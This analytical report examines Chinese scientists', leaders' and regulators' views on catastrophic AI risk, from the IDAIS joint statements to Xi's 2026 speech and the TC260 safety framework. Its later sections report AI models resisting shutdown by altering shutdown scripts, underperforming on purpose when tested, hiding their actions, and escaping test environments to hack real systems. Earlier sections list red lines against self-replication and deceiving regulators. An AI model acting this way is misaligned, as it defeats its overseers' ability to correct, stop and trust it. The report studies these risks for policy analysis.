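None of these six scientists gives a probability of disaster in these speeches and interviews, so their views cannot be compared directly with the medians from the AI Impacts surveys. Yao comes closest to giving a date, but he says only that AGI is coming sooner than people expected.

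### Joint statements up to Shanghai

Zeng signed the two best-known Western appeals of 2023, the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Chinese scientists then began co-writing statements with Western colleagues. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The participants published their statement on the eve of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

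The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the scientists' statement in English and Chinese. In English, the signatories wrote that "we believe AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is stronger because it uses *jiang* (将), meaning "will", instead of "may". This could be a translator's error, but clearly nobody softened the warning for Chinese readers. The statement also goes further than the declaration that the American, Chinese and other governments signed at Bletchley that week, which refers to "unintended issues of control". The scientists asked governments to register and audit powerful models and to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. They wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

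The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, defined the red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions to increase its power unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
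- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross these red lines, and countries could close their markets to products from places with weaker rules. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and a head of research at ByteDance both signed, although their companies would have had to provide this proof. The red lines reached purely Western policy circles a year later, when World Economic Forum (2025) proposed similar limits on self-replication, hacking and weapons, and acknowledged the Beijing statement as an earlier version of the idea.

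In Venice that September, the participants described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it whoever pays, and asked states to keep cooperation on it separate from their wider rivalry. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes emergency plans, independent audits and ways for one state to check another's claims. Such checks bear directly on the racing claim because they could give a racing government the assurance it needs before it stops.

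The Shanghai statement of July 2025 is the most urgent about loss of control. Earlier signatories had mostly described it as a future danger, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They again asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, and for research on systems that are safe by design.

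The table lists the signatories based in China and draws mainly on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The London statement is discussed further below.

| Dialogue | Danger described | When | Signatories based in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Existential risk from misuse, loss of control and weakened institutions | "In the coming decades" | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang |
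| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic or existential risk from misuse and loss of control | "Within our lifetimes" | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe for all humanity from misuse or loss of control | "At any time" | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
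| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and escape from human control | Early signs in existing systems | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tian Tian, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Gao Qiqi, Brian Tse, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological weapons, with loss of control as a later danger | Cyberattacks within a year | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others |

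One copy of the Venice list omits Zhang Ya-Qin, but *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, by FAR.AI, an American safety organisation that helped to found the series, counts him as a signatory. Zeng signed the first three statements but not the Shanghai one, and Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting without signing, although two researchers from his laboratory did sign. Not signing doesn't prove that either man disagreed, since Zhou warned publicly about loss of control and Zeng later gave stronger warnings elsewhere.

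### From superintelligence to cyberattacks

Zeng also backed an international appeal for red lines in September 2025. The following month, Western campaigners published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be safe. Zeng's People's Daily interview took up the same question. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) is the English version of that interview, published under the heading "Better slow than sorry" with an introductory editors' note about the letter. So in February 2026 the party's own press printed the argument for slowing down.

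It did so in a form that suited China. The interviewer accused "some developed countries" of pressing the accelerator to the floor, and Zeng said that the most technologically advanced developed countries had a particular duty to avoid reckless development. He also praised the Chinese government's governance proposals. The interview doesn't show whether the newspaper would print a call for China to stop first, which would have been much harder to publish.

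In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, an annual meeting run by China's cyberspace regulator. Around 40 experts contributed. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, they described dangers to strategic stability "and even human survival", including loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. They proposed shared testing and early warning under the United Nations, and emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments or stopping the release of a model.

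Its recommendations resemble those of the Venice declaration, but this time the experts were writing for a body close to the regulator, which may pay more attention to them as a result. The conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Concordia, which would have liked to report more official interest, concludes that experts rather than political leaders were still driving the discussion.

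The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, focused on misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the text, in which the signatories predict that small groups with very little capacity of their own will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They expect biological misuse to follow. Near the end, they say the present trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning of further dangers, including loss of control. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang signed.

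The scientists may have changed their emphasis without becoming less afraid of losing control. Models had become much better at hacking, and governments that distrust each other can more easily agree to stop terrorists than to restrain their own laboratories. The signatories also asked for a demanding legal agreement under which dangerous abilities would trigger testing and a delayed release. They stressed this for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies have built much of their international following on such models, so Yao and Zhang endorsed a restriction that could hurt Chinese firms in particular.

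### The doubters

Scientists who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk don't usually hold conferences to say so, which makes their views harder to collect than those of scientists who are worried. They also disagree with one another, and several accept part of the case for concern.

Some think the danger is real but far off. Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, and his colleague Hu Naying both signed the Shanghai statement. Four months later, CAICT ranked loss of control over AGI as a "medium-low" priority in a report, because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. The two positions are consistent, since a person can think that AI might escape human control someday and still put data leaks first this year, as most of the Western researchers in O'Donovan and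 colleagues' survey probably would.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor who served on the UN's advisory body on AI, similarly distinguished immediate risks from uncertain future ones at Concordia's 2024 forum. She also called China a "leading follower" whose rules need to help its technology develop while making legal responsibilities clear. A country that is behind has reason to resist a general slowdown, because it could make the country's disadvantage permanent. That reason would hold even if AI were extremely dangerous, so we can infer little from her argument about how dangerous she thinks it is.

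Some Chinese scientists have technical doubts about large language models. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) that these models mostly calculate the most likely output and lack genuine perception. Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long compared systems that learn from large amounts of data to parrots. He would rather build something like a crow, which can work out how to crack a nut. If they are right, making today's models larger won't be enough to produce a superintelligence.

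That would remove one route to disaster but leave others. Zhu wants to build AGI by a different method, and Wu gave his interview because of growing worries about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A program could break into a power station's computers without genuine perception. In the UN briefing where he warned of extinction, Zeng also said that current generative AI only seems intelligent and has no real understanding. Yann LeCun also considers language models a dead end but concludes that there is less to fear, so both the doubt and the disagreement about what it implies extend beyond China.

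The political objection is that existential risk is a Western preoccupation, or a respectable excuse for holding China back. Sarah Sun makes a version of this objection when she complains about people who warn of catastrophe while asking for tighter chip controls. That is a reasonable ground for suspecting their motives, but a self-interested warning can still be correct. Someone who makes the objection may also still believe that AI could escape human control.

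Gao Wen, who said in December 2026 that "development is paramount", is the most revealing case. Two years earlier, he gave a talk at Concordia's forum on the safety risks of AGI. He distinguished technical faults in the systems from dangers that come with further progress and from ethical problems in their use. He took these risks seriously enough to recommend research into how models reach their answers, control over their values, technical standards and international cooperation. The claim that Chinese scientists are ignorant of the danger doesn't apply to him, but he might well be an example of racing.

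### The 2026 call to pace the frontier

Gao spoke after leading figures in American AI called for slower development in September 2026, under the slogan "pacing the frontier". The Chinese experts whom journalists quoted in the following months mostly rejected the idea, usually citing the need for development and distrust of American motives. They spent less time disputing that advanced AI might be dangerous.

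Some Chinese scientists had supported parts of the same programme before the call came out. Zeng had asked for a slower pace in February, and in April Yao and Zhang had endorsed delaying the release of models with dangerous abilities. But a delay that depends on test results is a much narrower demand than a slowdown of all frontier research. The delay would apply equally to Chinese and American models with the same abilities, whereas the September proposal came from companies that were ahead. A Chinese scientist could therefore support the delay and reject the slowdown without changing their mind about the risk.

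### How many scientists share these fears?

Wasil and Durgin made the most direct attempt to compare expert discussion in China and the United States. They searched Chinese sources for the usual term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), then searched again using related terms they had found, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured statements by officials and by academics at leading institutions. Their American search was similar but concentrated on policymakers and testimony to Congress. In both countries they found experts who feared AGI, an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid self-improvement) and systems that escape human control. Only in the Chinese texts did they find concern about AI output that violates socialist values or incites people to overthrow the state.

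The study describes the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as "some influential minority", but it did not count them. It looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, left out the debate about whether those risks are plausible, and describes its own search as neither systematic nor comprehensive. A search for Chinese scientists who dismiss existential risk would have found some too. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that Chinese scientists are ignorant of these risks, but it doesn't show whether the minority is 5% of the field or 45%.

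It quotes Fang Bingxing, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems might evolve to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves, with disastrous results for humanity. This quotation deserves particular weight because he wrote it well before ChatGPT and before Chinese leaders spoke publicly about loss of control. Fang helped build China's internet censorship system, so he is an insider who is unlikely to be repeating foreign ideas to please a foreign audience.

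The joint statements are weaker evidence of how widespread such fears are. Twenty-five people based in China signed at least one of the first four, and 14 of them signed only one. The signatories therefore include more than Yao and his closest colleagues, but they are still a tiny share of the country's many thousands of AI researchers. The organisers decide whom to invite, and not everyone who attends signs. Tsinghua AIR (2023) reported that more than 20 experts attended the first dialogue and that only some of them signed the statement. The same few people also represent Chinese science elsewhere. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says was created by an "internationally connected group of policy entrepreneurs".

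Negotiation also obscures individual opinions. Zhang Ya-Qin signed statements in October 2023 and March 2024 demanding that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety, but when he spoke for himself at a forum in July 2024, he asked for 10%. He may have wanted to suggest a more realistic first step, or he may never have cared much about the larger figure. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported the full third at the same forum, although he had signed neither statement.

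The fears have spread somewhat beyond the scientists who attend these dialogues. At the 2024 forum, Xiong Deyi of Tianjin University spoke about misaligned systems and catastrophic misuse. Xiao Xi, a scholar of international relations at Jilin University, has written in a Chinese academic journal that AI models stripped of their safeguards could help terrorists make biological weapons. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also writing in a Chinese journal, cited scientists' warnings about superintelligence and argued that the central government should have legal power to suspend the most dangerous AI work. In June 2026 a group at Fudan University led by Yang Qingfeng published a report on artificial superintelligence, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*. Articles written for Chinese academics are probably a better guide to opinion in China than declarations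 that foreigners helped draft, but a handful of articles cannot show what most researchers think.

Most of these weaknesses affect the Western signatories too. Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all of the first four statements. So did Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide, who run organisations behind the dialogues. Others, such as Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, lead groups that campaign on AI risk, so the Western signatories are not a random sample of AI researchers either. But readers can compare Bengio's views with those of thousands of survey respondents, many of whom work in North America and Europe, while for Yao and Zeng they have only the indirect evidence on Asian-educated researchers from the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

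## What Chinese leaders have said

China's leaders have called for human control of AI since at least 2023, usually in a sentence or two and without explaining what might go wrong. In July 2026 Xi Jinping went further and told an international audience in Shanghai that measures against loss of control must keep improving. Analysts disagree about how much this reveals. Much of the speech repeats phrases Chinese officials had used for years, so comparing it with earlier texts helps show which parts were new.

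### From a red line to "loss of control"

At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang said that people must control machines and never the reverse, and that AI development needed a red line (*hongxian*, 红线) that nobody should cross. He did not define the red line, so listeners could not tell whether it protected humanity, the Communist Party's authority or both. The scientists who met in Beijing two months later listed five red lines.

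Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, spoke at Davos a year later. He compared AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, so the brakes in his comparison are there to let the car go faster. He also warned countries against competing without restraint, which suggests that at least one very senior official saw danger in a race. But the warning also suited China, which was behind the United States and could not freely buy the best American chips.

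Xi used stronger language at the April 2025 Politburo session, which Zheng Nanning briefed. According to the official summary, he said that AI brought "risks and challenges never encountered before" (前所未遇风险挑战) and asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The request for emergency response presumably means that the government expects something worse than chatbots giving forbidden answers, though the summary does not describe the emergencies. Xi also told officials to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI. The Minister of State Security was still quoting that instruction in September 2026, in an essay that Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

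Three months after that session, Li Qiang gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed on Xi's view that AI was on the verge of explosive growth, according to a summary by Geopolitechs (2025). Foreign journalists focused on his remarks about access. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained about the shortage of AI chips, according to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation days after Trump administration unveils low-regulation strategy*.

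Xi brought up loss of control at another Politburo session in January 2026, but he was discussing future technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's forum. She considers his speech at the World AI Conference that July his first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. Outsiders see only summaries of Politburo sessions, so he may have raised it earlier in private.

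In his 17 July speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) devoted the second of his four main points to risk and returned to the subject twice later. The table lists the main phrases with the official English version and their earlier uses.

| Chinese phrase | Official English | Closer translation | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always under human control" | The same | China's Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 |
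| 发展和安全并重 | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | Equal weight for development and *anquan* | The same initiative |
| 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | The same | Politburo session, April 2025 |
| 内生和衍生风险 | "inherent and secondary risks" | Risks that arise within AI and risks that derive from it | Similar terms in the AI Safety Governance Framework |
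| 防范失控 | "forestall loss of control" | Guard against loss of control | January 2026, about future technologies in general |

The promise to keep AI under human control, which sounds most like something a Western safety researcher would say, was therefore nearly three years old. The last two rows are more informative. *Neisheng* (内生), "inherent", describes risks from within the technology, such as a model behaving unpredictably because of how its developers trained it. *Yansheng* (衍生), "secondary" or "derived", describes risks that follow from AI's effects, plausibly including job losses. Xi mentions abuse and malicious use separately in the same sentence, so the two terms probably cover more than misuse.

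Xi uses the word *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", only once, near the end. In the Chinese, he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve. This link is weaker in the English version, where AI is advancing "at a staggering speed" and the measures need constant refinement. Xi doesn't consider Zeng Yi's alternative of slowing the technology down until safety catches up. He compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, much as Ding had compared it to a car with good brakes.

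The English version also makes Xi sound slightly more concerned about safety than the original does. In Chinese, he says that China gives development and *anquan* equal weight. In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security", which leaves out the equality with development.

### The security minister's list

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published a long essay on AI on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the CAC, the country's internet regulator. The magazine's readers are mostly Chinese officials, so the essay is probably better evidence than a conference speech of what the security services tell the rest of the government.

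Chen's main fear is that enemies will use AI against China. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his warnings about "hostile forces" that spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, foreign intelligence agencies that collect sensitive data, and Chinese users who give secrets to foreign chatbots. He also says that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and to attack critical infrastructure. Dima's *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea Partidului Comunist* (2026) reports that he names the models that worry him, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chen argues that the American military's use of AI in the war between Israel and Iran has changed the nature of warfare, and that whoever finds targets more accurately will gain the initiative.

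Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay does not mention human extinction. China Daily's account also does not mention any danger from an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report, calls the essay one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI, but finds that Chen thinks mainly in terms of political control, technological independence, foreign threats and rivalry. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore whom Dima quotes, says that China approaches AI safety adversarially rather than out of concern for humanity.

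That may be too harsh, because an attack on the power grid or the water supply could kill a great many people, and fear of one is a fear of catastrophic misuse. A security minister is also supposed to think about enemies, and an American intelligence chief asked for a similar essay would probably write mostly about China. But the essay came out two months after Xi's speech, and Chinese ministers normally take up their leader's new priorities quickly. If Xi had told the security services to treat loss of control as an urgent danger, it should have been prominent in Chen's list.

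Chen wants stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and laws that cover research as well as use. He also wants more research into chips and software. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and describes innovation as the main driving force, with security as the baseline requirement. Official texts rarely describe China as being in an AI race, but this one comes close. Like Trump, Chen treats AI as both a danger and a race to be won.

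### "Threat narratives"

The day before Chen's essay appeared, Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in English that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents his remarks as a response to the American executives who wanted to slow AI development.

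Guo's words in Chinese were rather different. According to Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), he complained about people "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事). In Yicai's account, the reporter had asked about American companies' claim that Chinese AI threatens the United States. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* describes a two-part question, about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's claim that China's AI threatens American national security. Xinhua's English report leaves out the second part.

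"Threat narratives" could describe stories about a Chinese threat at least as well as warnings about a machine takeover. "Fear-mongering" makes the second meaning much more likely, so English readers could easily conclude that Beijing had dismissed catastrophic risk. Guo does not mention the pace of development, loss of control or extinction in the quoted remarks.

He did in effect reject the proposal, since he asked all parties to promote the "open and inclusive development" of AI and offered no steps to slow it. But Amodei had proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies, and wanted to slow down without letting China overtake America, according to 24 Kanal's *Китай критикует заявления о необходимости жесткого регулирования ИИ*. A Chinese government terrified of superintelligence would still have had good reasons to refuse those terms.

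### How analysts read Xi's speech

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change. She writes in DigiChina's forum that when Chinese models lagged, the country's decision makers treated the safety of large models as a distant problem and thought regulating their uses was enough. Leaders' speeches left safety until the end or mentioned it briefly. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, Xi has given inherent risks and early warning a prominent place. He had also spoken about AI safety in some detail at a national science conference a few days earlier.

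The order of the speech and the new vocabulary support her, but she explains the change largely by incentives. She thinks China needs to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns if it wants to lead, and she leaves open whether the change is opportunistic. Xi could have responded to these pressures without becoming more afraid of AI.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains conflicting views on how far the concern goes. Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and says a leading AI safety researcher joked that he could have written Xi's remarks himself. Kristy Loke matches Xi's two kinds of risk to Western worries about misaligned systems and misuse. Alvin Wang Graylin is much more sceptical. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he found loss of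 control largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities. He expects proposals based on loss of control to fail in Beijing, and thinks cooperation against cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons has a better chance.

Triolo and Graylin may both be right, because Triolo concentrates on the speech and China's safety institutes, while Graylin describes officials and companies. Graylin also collected his impressions during the conference, before officials had time to act on the speech. His evidence shows what officials and companies cared about up to July 2026. It would be strong evidence against Lu's reading only if their priorities were still the same a year or two later.

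Arcesati thinks "human control" may mean something broader than Western researchers have in mind. An essay in the party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before Xi spoke, was about preserving human judgement and power as machines take over more decisions. Even a well-behaved AI system could threaten these if people come to rely on it. But she thinks the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" may reflect worry about flaws in the models themselves.

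Her reading fits the rest of the text well. Xi calls AI a "trusted tool" and asks how people can get along with "thinking machines", a question about living with AI that works. He also says that humanity's common values should shape the values of AI (用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能的价值观). That line comes from a passage about protecting the diversity of civilisations, and "common values of humanity" is a standard party phrase that Beijing uses in place of Western talk of universal values. Although the line could pass for a definition of alignment out of context, Xi seems to be objecting to American values in AI models more than to models that have the wrong goals.

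A third group of analysts treats the speech mainly as a bid for leadership. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, described it as a vision of AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. Evidence for this reading is the easiest to find, because it runs through so much of the speech. Xi celebrated the new cooperation organisation, whose 29 founding members included no major Western democracy. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings. In his passage on risk, he asked for AI to remain under human control, then immediately objected to countries that put their own security above everyone else's. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, observes that much of this was not aimed at politicians in Washington.

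He may also have had Washington in mind. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) notes that he and Trump had agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. A public statement on loss of control could have helped prepare for those talks.

A government could want to write the world's AI rules because it thinks AI is dangerous, because it wants influence, or both. Either motive could explain this speech, and we can't tell from the text alone which mattered more. What happens next could help settle the question. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of what models can do before release and to stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Such limits would burden those companies, especially if they covered dangerous capabilities as well as forbidden content.

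### Support for open models

In the speech, Xi also asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (鼓励开源开放、合作共享). This is the part of the speech that is hardest to reconcile with a fear of losing control, because an emergency response system could do little about copies of a model that nobody can recall. The London declaration had singled out open-weight models for that reason.

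He still supported the idea after the summer's incidents. At the BRICS summit in India, he proposed a global community for developing open models, according to 24 Kanal.

China has a great deal to gain from openness. Schaefer says that the popularity of free Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology, and Loke argues that openness is a theme of all four points of Xi's speech. Openness also helps China respond to American export controls, because developers abroad who build on Chinese models have a stake in China's success. But Schaefer notes that releasing models becomes more dangerous as they become more powerful.

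Xi may hold both positions because he believes that today's models are too weak to escape anyone's control but that later ones will need different treatment. Loke expects Beijing to sort open models by risk and test them before release, but not to ban them. Continued support for open models is therefore good evidence that Xi does not think current models could cause a disaster on their own, but weaker evidence about what he expects of the next generation.

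The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing, despite the July reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese models. He suggests that the companies had not heard about the plan, that officials disagreed over it, or that it was narrower than the reports implied.

### American leaders in the same months

Li Qiang talked about red lines in January 2024 but did not define them. American leaders had already been more specific and done more. Vice-President Kamala Harris had said in London two months earlier that AI could help to make biological weapons that endangered millions of lives, and President Biden had ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

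A year later the positions had reversed. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day before Ding gave his speech about brakes. In February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In July the Trump administration published its low-regulation strategy days before Li spoke in Shanghai. China's leaders had become somewhat more specific by then, but the reversal came mostly from the change of government in Washington.

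The contrast remained in September 2026. On the day Chen's essay appeared, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump said that guardrails were possible but that "negative" forces were exaggerating the problem and that what they described would not happen. He added that whoever wins in AI wins everything, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, citing the Wall Street Journal. Asked about the same proposals a day later, Guo also declined to support a slowdown, but he did not claim that the dangers were imaginary.

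## What Chinese policy documents treat as a risk

The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI might develop in ways people can neither foresee nor control. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, published the framework on 14 September 2026, the same day a Foreign Ministry spokesman complained about "threat narratives". It is the third edition of the most detailed official Chinese account of AI risks, and each edition has given more attention to catastrophic risk than the last. But companies don't have to follow the framework, other official documents give the same dangers a low priority or omit them, and China's binding AI rules mostly deal with other problems.

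### Who writes the framework

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and many outside specialists contribute to the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to the second edition. For the third, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, and companies and research institutes, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, counts 26 organisations in all. The framework is therefore good evidence of what the regulator and the specialists around it can agree on, but not of what the Politburo thinks.

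The framework is not legally binding, but a company that ignores it might have a harder time with the CAC. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, though they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

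Parts of the framework have already influenced regulation. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. By that autumn, some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. These early results addressed problems such as fake videos, not the loss of human control over AI. Ten days after the second edition came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

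Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. This matters because its warnings would be weaker evidence of concern if TC260 wrote it mainly to impress foreigners. TC260 released all three editions during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. When diplomats gathered at the United Nations a week after the second edition came out, China promoted a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI. However, TC260 does publish each edition in English as well as Chinese, and it presented the first as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

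### How the three editions changed

| Subject | First edition, September 2024 | Second edition, September 2025 | Third edition, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might one day gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, a principle on preventing loss of control, and emergency shut-off mechanisms | Warns of AI that improves itself, and describes reported cases of models that resisted shutdown, deceived testers or broke out of tests |
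| Biological and chemical misuse | Criminals might obtain knowledge of weapons | Adds a fuller passage on extremists and terrorists, and proposes removing sensitive training data | Calls for agreed principles on catastrophic AI risks in general |
| Open-weight models | No authoritative discussion | Defects may spread to other models, and criminals may train malicious ones | Users may remove the safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
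| Human survival | Implied in the loss-of-control scenario | Experts writing on the CAC's website connect the new principle with human survival | Promises prompt action against risks to "human survival and development" |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treats loss of control as a distant possibility. It does not rule out that AI could "independently acquire external resources, reproduce itself, generate self-awareness" and then compete with humans for control (translation from China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks*, 2024). It lists this scenario among the risks of using AI because the category of "derivative" risks, such as effects on employment, first appeared in the second edition.

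The framework's second edition warned that people might lose control of AI if it made a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then began to gather resources and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Many Western researchers have made a similar argument about an intelligence explosion. The drafters also made preventing loss of control one of the governing principles. They wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

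In the third edition, TC260 cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to stop. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of the test environment and hacked real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no companies, but the last case closely resembles the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July. TC260 concludes that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can control and interrupt AI, and whether safety tests measure what they should.

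The third edition borrows heavily from Xi's July speech, but it also covers shutdown scripts and models that cheat in tests, which Xi did not discuss, so the drafters must have followed the technical reports themselves. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, also asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

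The same passage helps answer a question Rebecca Arcesati left open, which is whether Chinese officials understand alignment as international safety researchers do. In TC260's examples, a model pursues its task against the wishes of the people in charge, and none of the examples involves forbidden content. Elsewhere in the framework, however, the drafters worry that false or biased training data will upset a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce illegal information. They evidently use "alignment" to mean both keeping a model under human control and keeping it from producing forbidden content.

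The biggest change on biological and chemical weapons came in the second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first edition already mentioned that malicious actors might get access to weapons knowledge, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" means dangerous knowledge reaching the wrong people, not AI escaping from its makers, so counting how often the phrase appears would exaggerate Chinese concern about rogue systems.

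The drafters said that terrorists might use models that look up outside documents before answering. Their remedy was to keep sensitive material on weapons out of the training data. This would make a model less knowledgeable, but it wouldn't address the risk they described, because the model could still find the same material in an outside document. The third edition calls for research into internationally agreed principles on "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) from AI, and the CAC had flagged the combination of AI and biology as a risk shortly before, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

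Sheehan and Singer consider the second edition's passage on open-weight models the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. The passage warns that a flaw in one model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. But the only technical remedy TC260 offered was to better assess how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The third edition accepts two of the strongest arguments against releasing such models: anyone can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

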